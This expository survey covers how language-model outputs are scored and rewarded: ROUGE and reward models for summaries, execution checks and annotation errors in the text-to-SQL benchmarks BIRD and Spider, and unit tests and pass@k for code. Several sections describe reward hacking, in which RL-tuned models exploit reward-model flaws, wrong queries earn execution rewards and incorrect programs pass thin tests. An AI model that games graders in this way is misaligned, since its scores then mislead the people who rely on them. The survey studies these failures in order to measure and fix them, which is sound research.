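ROUGE initially predicted labelers' preferences only slightly better than chance, and no better than choosing the longer summary. On the RL-tuned model's summaries, it did no measurably better than chance, and log-probability fell to chance or slightly below. The reward model still agreed with labelers 62% of the time on these summaries, even though RL had tuned them to score well on it.

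Labelers also agreed with each other less on the RL-tuned model's summaries, so those pairs were probably harder to judge, and the other rows should be read with that in mind. If ROUGE had lost half its margin over chance, as the labelers did, it would have agreed with them 53.5% of the time, which is less than two standard errors above the measured 49.9%. This is some evidence that ROUGE lost a larger share of its margin than the labelers did, but not proof.

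A simple model shows how a metric can lose its signal without getting any worse. Suppose that its score is the summary's quality plus random noise from the choice of words, that both are normally distributed, and that their standard deviations are s and w. The metric then picks the better of two summaries with probability

1/2 + arcsin(s/√(s² + w²))/π.

If quality varies as much as the noise, the metric is right 75% of the time. If tuning makes the summaries more uniform, so that quality varies only a quarter as much while the noise stays the same, the metric is right 58% of the time because the differences in quality are harder to detect.

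Researchers have disagreed about whether metrics conflict more when summaries are good. In 2019, Peyrard's *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* found that metrics that behaved alike on average-scoring summaries strongly disagreed on high-scoring ones. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the experiments and found the same disagreement within any narrow range of scores, high or low. They suggest that the metrics disagree because similar summaries are difficult to rank.

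That can't fully explain ROUGE's failure, because ROUGE also fails when the difference in quality is large. On Reddit posts, the RL-tuned models got slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised models, even though labelers clearly preferred them. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) notes the same pattern in later work, where people much preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of earlier models fine-tuned for the task, but GPT-3's ROUGE scores were significantly lower. As with BLEU, a summary can't get a higher ROUGE score for being better than its reference.

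ROUGE can still be informative when the reference defines what a good answer must contain. *BenGER* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between ROUGE scores and human grades for 45 solutions to German legal problems. The graders did not know who or what had written each solution, but they used a rubric based on the reference solution, so some correlation was to be expected.

### Optimizing the reward model too far

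The reward model agreed with labelers about as often as they agreed with each other, but it had specific weaknesses. In one test, labelers improved existing summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The smaller reward model usually gave a higher score to a reference summary with "What should I do?" added at the end, even on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. RL can exploit errors like these because it is easy to add a question or a few extra words.

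Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize the reward by tuning several models against an earlier reward model with different values of β. A smaller β let the model move further from the supervised one. Labelers then compared each model's summaries with the references. Light tuning improved the summaries, but with further tuning labelers liked them less even as the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually, its predictions were anti-correlated with labelers' actual preferences.

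OpenAI published an example of a summary by an over-optimized model. The post it summarizes is by a 28-year-old who asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. The summary begins with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and becomes less coherent and more abusive. The best summaries in the experiment had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human references. Beyond that level, the reward model was scoring text unlike almost anything it had learned from, which may be why its scores became misleading.

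The researchers sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post from a supervised model and kept the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n. When they scored the summaries with ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used the reward models.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives formulas for this rise and fall. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward is approximately

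d(α − β ln d) for RL, and d(α − βd) for best-of-n.

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and β is unrelated to the penalty in Stiennon and colleagues' reward. Quality peaks where the derivative is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1) for RL and d = α/(2β) for best-of-n. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so tuning could go further before quality fell. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

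In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point, but at a given distance, the model was no better with the penalty than without it. The researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. A second reward model replaced human judges, so the curve would not show any loss of quality that neither reward model detected, such as one caused by excessive length.

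Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that tune a model directly on human comparisons. The RL formula also fitted these methods' results, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimization with these methods can begin before the model has finished one pass through its training data.

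Still, an imperfect reward doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every output. It still ranks the outputs correctly, so best-of-n selection does no harm. Errors matter when they cause bad outputs to rank above better ones.

Experiments confirm that gains grow slowly as comparisons are added. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. Aouad and colleagues tested their formula for the achievable gain by training small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest reward model, a formula using √ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for one using ln M and 57.1%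 for one proportional to M. These results don't distinguish √ln M from ln M, but tests on larger reward models favored √ln M.

These are also best-case gains, because the researchers chose the number of samples at which the large model's score peaked for each reward model. A developer who has only the imperfect reward can't tell where that peak is. The researchers have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or with models tuned by RL.

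Yang and colleagues found that rubric rewards led to an even steeper decline in their science experiment than on medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. When they randomly removed about half of the rubric's criteria from the reward at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one criterion, the score fell by 16.4 points instead of 21.5.

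## Database queries checked by running them

Many questions about a database's contents have one right answer, whereas readers can reasonably disagree about which summary is better. People usually retrieve information from databases by writing queries in SQL, a specialized programming language. In text-to-SQL, a model turns an English question into an SQL query. A program can then run the query and compare its result with that of a human-written reference query.

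Researchers have relied heavily on two collections of such questions, Spider and BIRD. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (Deng, Chen and Zhang, 2022) lists Spider as having 10,181 questions on 200 databases. BIRD is newer, and its questions can come with a short note that explains, for example, how the database records something the question mentions.

### Four ways to score a query

Suppose a table called staff has three rows:

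| name | salary |
| --- | --- |
| Ana | 62,000 |
| Ben | 48,000 |
| Carla | 55,000 |

The question is who earns more than 50,000. The reference query, `SELECT name FROM staff WHERE salary > 50000`, returns Ana and Carla. One model writes the condition as `NOT salary <= 50000`, which is equivalent. Another writes `salary >= 50000`, which also includes anyone who earns exactly 50,000.

Exact text match accepts only a copy of the reference, so it rejects both queries. Clause matching, which Spider used as its official score, splits the query and the reference into parts and checks whether the parts match. It accepts the same conditions in a different order, but it also rejects both queries because their conditions differ from those in the reference.

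Execution accuracy (EX) is the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as the reference:

EX = (1/N) Σ 1[q̂ᵢ(Dᵢ) = qᵢ(Dᵢ)].

Here N is the number of questions, q̂ᵢ(Dᵢ) is the result of the model's query for question i on database Dᵢ, and qᵢ(Dᵢ) is the result of the reference query. The term 1[...] is 1 if the results match and 0 if they don't. Both models' queries return Ana and Carla, so both count as correct.

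Test-suite accuracy requires the two queries to agree on several databases, much as unit tests run a program on several inputs. If one of the databases includes someone who earns exactly 50,000, the wrong query returns that person too and fails:

| Condition | Exact text | Clause match | One database | Test suite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `NOT salary <= 50000` (right) | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
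| `salary >= 50000` (wrong) | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database. No program can decide this for every pair of queries, so a test suite can only approximate it. If the reference query is correct, exact text matching can only produce errors by rejecting correct queries, while comparing execution results produces errors almost entirely by accepting incorrect ones.

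### Building databases that expose wrong queries

Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, automatically generated test databases to expose mistakes in a model's queries. They could not know in advance which mistakes a model would make, so they made an average of 94 altered copies of each reference query. Each copy had a single change, such as a different comparison sign, number or column, or a missing condition. For the salary query, the copies could include `salary >= 50000` and `salary > 50001`.

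They then generated 1,000 random databases for each set of tables, with the same column types and links between tables as the original database. They filled these with random values, mixed with numbers and names from the reference query and close variants of them, so a salary column could include 50,000 and 50,001. A program went through the databases one at a time and kept a database only if the reference query and some altered copy gave different results on it but the same results on every database already kept.

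This left an average of 42 databases per question. Spider's original databases failed to expose 5% of the altered copies. The random databases missed less than 1%, and most of those were equivalent to the reference.

Zhong and colleagues used the suite to measure the errors of the older scores on 21 submissions to Spider's leaderboard:

| Error | Average share of queries | Worst submission |
| --- | --- | --- |
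| Clause matching rejects a good query | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| Clause matching accepts a bad query | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| One database accepts a bad query | 6.5% | 9.0% |

These figures depend on the suite's results being correct. To check those results, the researchers read 100 queries that passed the suite but failed clause matching, and all 100 were equivalent to their references.

Clause matching became less accurate as questions got harder and models improved. One of the better submissions got 61% of its queries right, but clause matching scored it about 8 points too low and ranked it below five less accurate submissions. Execution on one database made more errors overall, but these raised every submission's score by a similar amount, so they rarely changed the order. Its rank correlation with the suite was 0.98, compared with 0.91 for clause matching.

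The rank correlation of 0.91 is for a repaired clause matcher. A bug made Spider's official matcher ignore the conditions that join tables, and its rank correlation with the test suite was only 0.40.

The suite's databases exercise every part of the reference query but not necessarily every part of the model's, so a query that goes wrong only in an extreme case could still pass. Zhong and colleagues never saw a model write such a query, but they advised checking again once researchers began optimizing for the score.

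### Execution results as a reward

RL tuning can use the same comparison as its reward. *Reinforcing Code Generation* (Kulkarni and Srikumar, 2025) tuned models this way without showing them any reference queries. It used 2,961 questions about athletes and their medals, each with a stored answer. The reward was −100 if a query failed to run and 1 if it ran, plus up to 100 for overlap with the stored answer and another 1,000 for an exact match.

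SQLCoder-7B's accuracy on 578 test questions rose from 31.49% to 49.83%, close to the 52.08% of a version with ten times as many parameters. The share of its queries that failed to run dropped from 25.43% to 14.71%. A second model, CodeGemma-7B, also wrote fewer queries that failed to run, but it did not answer more questions correctly.

The sizes of these rewards mattered less than they seem to. The model wrote two queries for each question, and training subtracted the pair's average reward from each reward, then divided the result by the pair's standard deviation. Whenever the two rewards differed, the better query got a fixed positive value and the worse query got its negative. A perfect query paired with a partly right one therefore got the same value as a useless query paired with one that didn't run.

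A wrong query can also earn the execution reward. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, checked rewarded queries with VeriEQL, a program that tests whether two queries return the same results on all databases up to a certain size. In this test, an average of 32.8% of the rewarded queries were not equivalent to the reference, and the share did not fall during 300 steps of training. In one case, the reference averaged the totals of a customer's orders, while the model's query averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched because each of the customer's orders contained only one item.

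Zhu and Choi responded by reducing the reward from 1 to 0.8 when VeriEQL found a difference. They didn't reduce it to zero because VeriEQL can't handle every query. It may also be too strict, since some pairs of queries differ only on databases that would never occur in practice. Zhong and colleagues noted this problem with their own random databases, where a team could be recorded as the winner of a basketball game despite scoring fewer points.

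Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, prove that if queries with and without a certain error earn the same reward on average, the expected update does not specifically discourage that error. They also ran a simulation, without a language model, in which 30% of queries initially had a wrong condition and 20% had a faulty join. When faulty joins never changed the result, they still appeared in 20% of queries after 2,000 steps, while wrong conditions had fallen to 0.4%. When 30% of faulty joins changed the result, the rate of faulty joins fell to 5.4% by step 500.

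A reward can therefore reduce an error that it catches only some of the time. This may explain why lucky matches did not become more common after RL tuning on execution results in *Every Step Counts* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Before tuning, the paper's 4-billion-parameter model scored 85.6% on Spider's original databases and 75.4% on the test suite, a gap of 10.2 points. After a standard form of RL tuning, it scored 88.5% and 81.4%, a gap of 7.1 points. The gap for an 8-billion-parameter model narrowed from 12.3 points to 8.1. Most of the improvement was therefore real, although testing on a single database still overstated both models' accuracy.

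Running a query can also be an unreliable check because some results depend on the day it is run. Chan, Kalmath and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops*, tuned models on questions from an insurance company and report that accuracy rose from 18.8% to 40.6%. Many of the company's queries used the current date, so the researchers had to substitute a fixed date to get reproducible scores.

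### The 2026 audit of BIRD and Spider 2.0

All these checks assume that the reference query is right, but a recent audit found that it often isn't. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, January 2026) reports errors in 263 of the 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD's development set. In Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider, it reports errors in 76 of the 121 questions with public reference queries (62.8%).

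A language-model agent first inspected each question, its reference query and the database, and ran its own queries to test the annotation. Two researchers independently checked every error it reported, and the whole team discussed disagreements. They confirmed 83% of the agent's reports on BIRD Mini-Dev and 89% on Spider 2.0-Snow, then looked for similar errors in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also included 161 faulty questions that the company Arcwise had already found, which alone amounted to an error rate of 32.3%.

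Jin and Zhu sorted the errors into four types. The table gives the number of questions with each type, and some questions had more than one:

| Type of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The query doesn't match the question | 77 | 37 | The question excludes the endpoints of a range, but the query includes them |
| The query misreads the data or how the tables are organized | 152 | 44 | An event's budget is spread over several rows, but the query doesn't add them up |
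| The annotator lacks knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 | The question is about grades 1 to 12, but the query uses K-12 enrollment, which includes kindergarten |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables |

These errors are not equally serious. An ambiguous question may have a good reference query for one of its readings. But ambiguity can also make a question almost impossible to get right. For example, seven questions in Spider 2.0-Snow had an unstated requirement that the query remove quotation marks from the data.

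To measure the effect on scores, the researchers randomly sampled 100 examples from BIRD's full development set and corrected 48. They changed 41 reference queries, 19 questions and 17 explanatory notes, and in six cases they edited the database so that a wrong query would no longer return the right result. They ran 16 publicly available systems on the original and corrected versions.

Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected questions and four scored lower. Systems moved an average of five places in the ranking, and some moved nine. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first. OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh.

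The 16 systems ranked similarly on the original 100 questions and on the full development set, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation between their rankings on the original and corrected questions was only 0.32, which is too low to distinguish from zero with 16 systems. A score near 70% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a move of one or two places means little, but CHESS scored 19 points higher on the corrected questions than on the originals.

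The corrections may be biased toward readings that language models tend to produce, because the researchers revised each question until they and the language-model agent agreed. This could favor the leading systems, which all use such models. However, people made the final decisions, and many of the errors, such as including the endpoints of a range, leave little room for interpretation.

### How a better query loses points

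CHESS rose mainly because its good answers had been marked wrong against faulty reference queries. Correcting only the reference query changed CHESS's result from wrong to right on 12 questions, and on 11 of these its query matched the new reference. In five of the 12, the annotator had left out the keyword DISTINCT, which stops a query from counting the same item more than once.

SFT CodeS-15B, which was trained by imitation, fell from 56% to 52%. On two questions, it lost credit because it had left out DISTINCT, as the annotator had. CHESS prompts an existing model and was not itself tuned by RL, so this problem affects any system that avoids its annotators' mistakes.

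Suppose that a share e of the reference queries is wrong. A model answers a share a of the other questions correctly, and on the questions with wrong references it repeats the annotator's mistake a share m of the time. Its measured accuracy is then

(1 − e)a + em.

Jin and Zhu also released a version of Mini-Dev that keeps the original questions and corrects only the reference queries, 16.1% of which needed changes. If every correction changes the result, a model that answers every question correctly would score about 84% on the original references. A model that correctly answers 90% of the questions whose references needed no changes, and repeats 60% of the annotators' mistakes on the rest, would score 85%.

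Execution accuracy accepts a query that is worded better than the annotator's, but it counts a better answer as wrong, because the reference result comes from running the annotator's query.

### Training on wrong references

When the comparison with a reference is used as a reward, a model that answers correctly gets no reward if the reference is wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 training questions from BIRD, then tuned five models on the original and corrected versions. On a corrected test set, the models tuned on the original questions were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those tuned on the corrected ones.

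An algorithm that adjusts rewards for noise did not reliably help. It assumes that errors occur at random, but annotators' mistakes are often systematic. If they regularly leave out DISTINCT, training rewards the model for leaving it out too. Zhu and Choi found that a model tuned on uncorrected data used DISTINCT correctly on only 5 of 30 questions that required it.

They also tuned Kimi-K2.6, a strong open model, on two versions of BIRD's training data. Tuning on about 2,500 corrected questions raised its accuracy on two corrected versions of Mini-Dev by 7.2 and 5.0 points. Tuning on the original data, which had 3.8 times as many questions, lowered it by 7.0 and 5.0 points. The untuned model was therefore more accurate than the one RL had trained to agree with the annotators. All three studies come from overlapping teams at the University of Illinois, so other researchers still need to replicate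 the training results.

### Repairs and the questions that remain

The benchmarks' maintainers have revised them since the audit. On October 29, 2025, the Spider 2.0 team reported in xlang-ai's *Spider 2.0* repository that it had fixed its scoring software and updated the affected results. It also revised the reference queries that day, whereas Jin and Zhu had used the August version. BIRD (2025) announced on November 6 that a team led by five PhD researchers had reviewed every question in its development set after user feedback. The audit's error rates may therefore be too high for the current versions.

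Correcting references takes a lot of work. Zhu and Choi had SQL experts check each question in their training set in two to four rounds, and 16.2% of the first corrections failed the next check. A language-model reviewer found only 24.5% of the faulty questions, although 90.6% of the questions it flagged were faulty. Zhu and Choi also had to change the scoring rules for some questions. For example, if a question asks for any two papers by an author, the grader must accept every valid pair.

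With corrected data and a more detailed reward, their best model scored 93.0% on Mini-Dev with only the queries corrected, and 94.2% with the questions and notes corrected too. They call this human-level because BIRD's leaderboard lists 92.96% for a group of data engineers and database students. But that group answered different questions, from BIRD's hidden test set. To show that the model equals or exceeds people, researchers would need to test both on the same corrected questions.

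Zhu and Choi read all the remaining failures and judged that in 69% of them, the model had interpreted an ambiguous question in a valid way that differed from the reference. There were 24 such cases on the first version and 20 on the second. If the grader had accepted them, the model would have scored about 98% on both, so most of the measured error came from the test. However, Zhu and Choi were judging their own model and may have been generous about what counts as a valid interpretation.

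Zhong and colleagues had suggested storing several reference queries for each question, as some translation tests store several translations. This would give models credit for more valid readings of a question, but only those an annotator had thought of.

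## Short programs checked by unit tests

Evaluators can usually check short programs, unlike database queries, without a reference solution. They write unit tests, each of which runs the code on a chosen input and checks the output. For a function that determines whether a number is prime, one test can check that it returns True for 11, and another that it returns False for 1. People can work out these answers from the task description, and any program that behaves correctly will pass, however it is written.

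### HumanEval and the failure of text matching

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, to test OpenAI's early programming model Codex. Each problem consists of the first line of a function and a short description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem check the result. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex had learned from public code on GitHub, which contains solutions to many published exercises. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8% and the general-purpose model GPT-3 solved none.

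The researchers also compared Codex's programs with reference solutions using BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures how many word sequences two texts share. The scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher.

Codex's attempts at the prime-number problem suggest why similarity to a reference program is a poor test of correctness. Three of the eight attempts that the paper prints try every divisor from 2 upward and are wrong only because they return True for 1. One of the correct attempts handles small and even numbers first, then tries odd divisors up to the square root. If the reference tried every divisor, the wrong programs would share more text with it than this correct one. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) also found little correlation between BLEU and the share of programs that worked. Renaming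 a program's variables can lower its BLEU score without changing what it does.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

A programmer can try several programs and keep one that passes the tests. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes, averaged over all problems. If each attempt passes independently with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The evaluator doesn't know p, so Chen and colleagues had the model write n programs for each problem, with n at least as large as k, and counted the number c that passed. Now imagine picking k of the n programs at random. There are C(n, k) ways to do this, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and C(n − c, k) of them pick only failures. The share that include at least one success is

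1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over repeated experiments. Any k of the n programs are independent attempts, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The expected share of k-program selections that contain only failures is therefore also (1 − p)^k.

Suppose that 3 of 10 programs pass. Then

pass@1 = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, and

pass@5 = 1 − C(7, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

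Putting the observed pass rate of 0.3 into 1 − (1 − p)^5 would give only 0.832. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is too low on average, because overestimates and underestimates of p don't cancel once the formula raises 1 − p to a power.

Codex wrote at least one working program in 100 attempts for 70.2% of the problems (its pass@100), and a version trained further on correct functions did so for 77.5%. A user benefits from 100 attempts only with some way to pick a good one. Picking the further-trained version's program with the highest average log-probability, without running the tests, gave a working program for only 44.5% of the problems.

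### Wrong programs that pass

A finite set of tests can't cover every input. If the tests for the prime-number problem left out 1, the three faulty programs would pass.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured how often this happens by building EvalPlus, which adds tests to existing benchmarks. For each HumanEval problem, ChatGPT read a reference solution and wrote about 30 inputs. A program then produced about 1,000 more by making small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. For about half the problems, the researchers also wrote rules about which inputs were valid. By their count, the average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1.

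GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Converting the published percentages back into numbers of problems shows how many wrong programs the original tests had accepted, if we count a program as wrong when it fails the larger set:

| Model | Passed original tests | Passed all tests | Share of wrong programs that the original tests accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeGen-2B | 40 | 34 | 5% |
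| StarCoder | 56 | 48 | 7% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 85 | 70 | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 27% |
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 51% |

The original tests caught nearly all of the weakest model's wrong programs but only about half of GPT-4's. The pattern isn't perfectly regular, since the tests missed only 13% of the wrong programs from Phind-CodeLlama, which scored almost as well as ChatGPT on them. Still, a weak model's mistakes probably show up on almost any input, while a strong model's remaining mistakes mostly involve unusual inputs. The same tests can therefore become less reliable as models improve.

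Liu and colleagues also report that two open models overtook ChatGPT on the larger set, but the evidence is weak. When each model always output its most probable next token, Phind-CodeLlama solved 110 problems, WizardCoder-CodeLlama 106, and ChatGPT 104. With random sampling, ChatGPT scored higher than WizardCoder-CodeLlama, by 62.5% to 54.5%.

Programmers often judge tests by their coverage, which is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests run. Tests with high coverage can still miss errors. For example, ChatGPT wrote a program that was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. The program sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which doesn't preserve order. HumanEval's tests ran the faulty line, but the order happened to be correct for the inputs they used.

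To see how much coverage helps, Liu and colleagues picked a small group of tests that ran the same branches as the full set. These tests exposed only 4 of the 20 GPT-4 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the full set. A second group, chosen from tests that other models' wrong programs had failed, exposed 16 of the 20 with only two or three more tests per problem.

Generating hundreds of tests automatically does require a reference program, because nobody can work out that many expected outputs by hand. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, or 11%. One rejected December 31, 1999 as a date because of missing brackets, and none of the original tests exposed the mistake. They rewrote and tested all the references before using them to compute expected outputs. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, ran the official solution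 to each of the 70 problems in one set on that problem's tests and discarded the 12 whose solutions failed.

### New problems and better tests

HumanEval is now too easy and too widely copied to separate strong models. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects new problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records their release dates, so that evaluators can use only problems released after a model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench problems have 17 tests on average, according to *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026).

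Testing a model on problems newer than its training data protects against contamination only if evaluators keep adding problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports results on 454 LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to May 2025 and on 333 problems from LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder collection, the newest of which date from July 2025. Neither set can rule out contamination in a model whose training data runs into 2026. Difficulty also affects what a score shows. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) notes that many LeetCode problems mainly test quick implementation or knowledge of standard functions, so a high score on them may not show much skill with algorithms.

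Better tests also improve training, since RL rewards wrong programs that pass. *CodeContests-O* (2026) generated tests over several rounds, using feedback from each round to improve the next. A 7-billion-parameter model tuned with these tests as the reward solved 34.57% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 27.10% when tuned on the original CodeContests data, and 29.61% and 26.54% when tuned on two rival collections. The researchers conclude that the quality of tests matters more than their number, although the collections may also differ in other ways.

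### Programming contests in 2026

Unit tests score a program without comparing it to a human's, so a model can score higher than every human contestant. A system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC did this on the problems from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the world championship for secondary-school programmers. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that it scored 535.4 out of 600 under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. The best of nearly 400 contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). A gold medal required 361.12.

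This isn't evidence for RL, because the model's specialized contest training consisted only of imitating reasoning written by other models. The system also used a procedure called GenCorrect, which generates varied solutions, evaluates them and revises them. For a smaller model tuned with both imitation and RL, GenCorrect raised the score on the 2025 problems from 291 to 468. The specialized training had raised that model's score by less, from 130 to 291.

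Contest scores have a ceiling. Two programs that pass every test within the time limit get the same score, even if one is clearer or faster.

### Does RL add ability or only reliability?

RL tuning usually raises pass@1, but researchers disagree about whether it lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL-tuned models with the base models they started from. The RL-tuned models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them, on programming as well as mathematics. The researchers concluded that RL makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, but also makes it lose some of the rare ones.

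Here is how such a reversal can happen with just two problems:

| | Success rate on easier problem | Success rate on harder problem | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| RL-tuned model | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

The base model moves ahead at the seventh attempt. RL can fail to preserve the rare solution because training rarely samples it. If training uses eight attempts per problem, all eight will fail on the harder problem 85% of the time. They then get the same reward, so there is no success to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) tries to solve this by changing the order of the training problems. Updates from other problems can also make the rare solution even less likely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that RL helps when a model's most common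 answer is correct, and does harm when the correct answer is present but less common.

The measured losses are often small. In one stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems listed by Yue and colleagues, the base model solved 23 and the RL-tuned model solved 20. The tuned model lost four problems and gained one, a difference that could easily be chance. On a mathematics test, the base model solved 69.1% of the problems within 256 attempts (pass@256), and six models tuned with different RL methods solved between 67.0% and 69.7%. The loss was clearer with more training. After 450 steps, one method's pass@256 had dropped to 63.9%, while its pass@1 had risen to 28.3% from the base model's 10.2%. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also reports that RL-tuned models lost more problems than they gained.

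One reply is that RL needs longer training with a better method. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained for longer found strategies that base models could not reach even with extensive sampling. NVIDIA, where the method was developed, has since described performance plateaus and tried to overcome them with more attempts per problem.

The most striking result for programming comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which used artificial families of problems that the base model never solved in many attempts. During RL, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy suddenly rose to almost 100%. This shows that RL can make a big practical difference, but not that the base model's chance of success was exactly zero. After 256 failures in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is still 1.2%.

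### Lucky successes and rare ones

Another reply is that a model can succeed by luck when k is large. In mathematics, it can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and concludes that RL does encourage correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading the solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-tuned model for 23 of 25. The sample is small, but it suggests that luck can't explain much of the base model's success on GSM8K.

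Yue and colleagues consider lucky guesses nearly impossible in programming because a program must pass every test, but this holds only if the tests are good. If a model writes a wrong program that passes the tests on just 0.5% of attempts, there is a 72% chance that at least one of 256 attempts will do so. Two of the three programming benchmarks in their study reduce this problem by using the larger test sets from EvalPlus.

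Even with perfect tests, pass@k gives a rare success almost as much credit as a dependable one when k is large. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving. It proposes reporting the share of problems that a model solves with at least a chosen probability. In the two-problem example, the base model solves both problems at a 1% threshold and neither at a 50% threshold, while the RL-tuned model solves one at either threshold. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32, which reduces the credit for lucky successes but also misses solutions that a longer search would find.

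### Evidence from controlled training and individual problems

Some of the disagreement comes from testing different tasks. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that controlled what models had learned before RL. RL raised pass@128 only on tasks that earlier training had not covered heavily, and only when the RL problems were neither too easy nor too hard. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which earlier training covers well. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar view as the current consensus.

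*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve others, so the total number of solvable problems fell despite real gains. When the researchers trained only on problems where the initial attempts had all failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

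Some of this movement could be chance. A model with a constant success rate of 0.3% on a problem will solve it within 256 attempts only 54% of the time. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) addresses this by resampling the problems that only one model solved. Its subtitle, "Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach", summarises its sceptical conclusion. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining the model's internal representations. RL changed the distribution of final outputs but not how the model represented errors in arithmetic reasoning.

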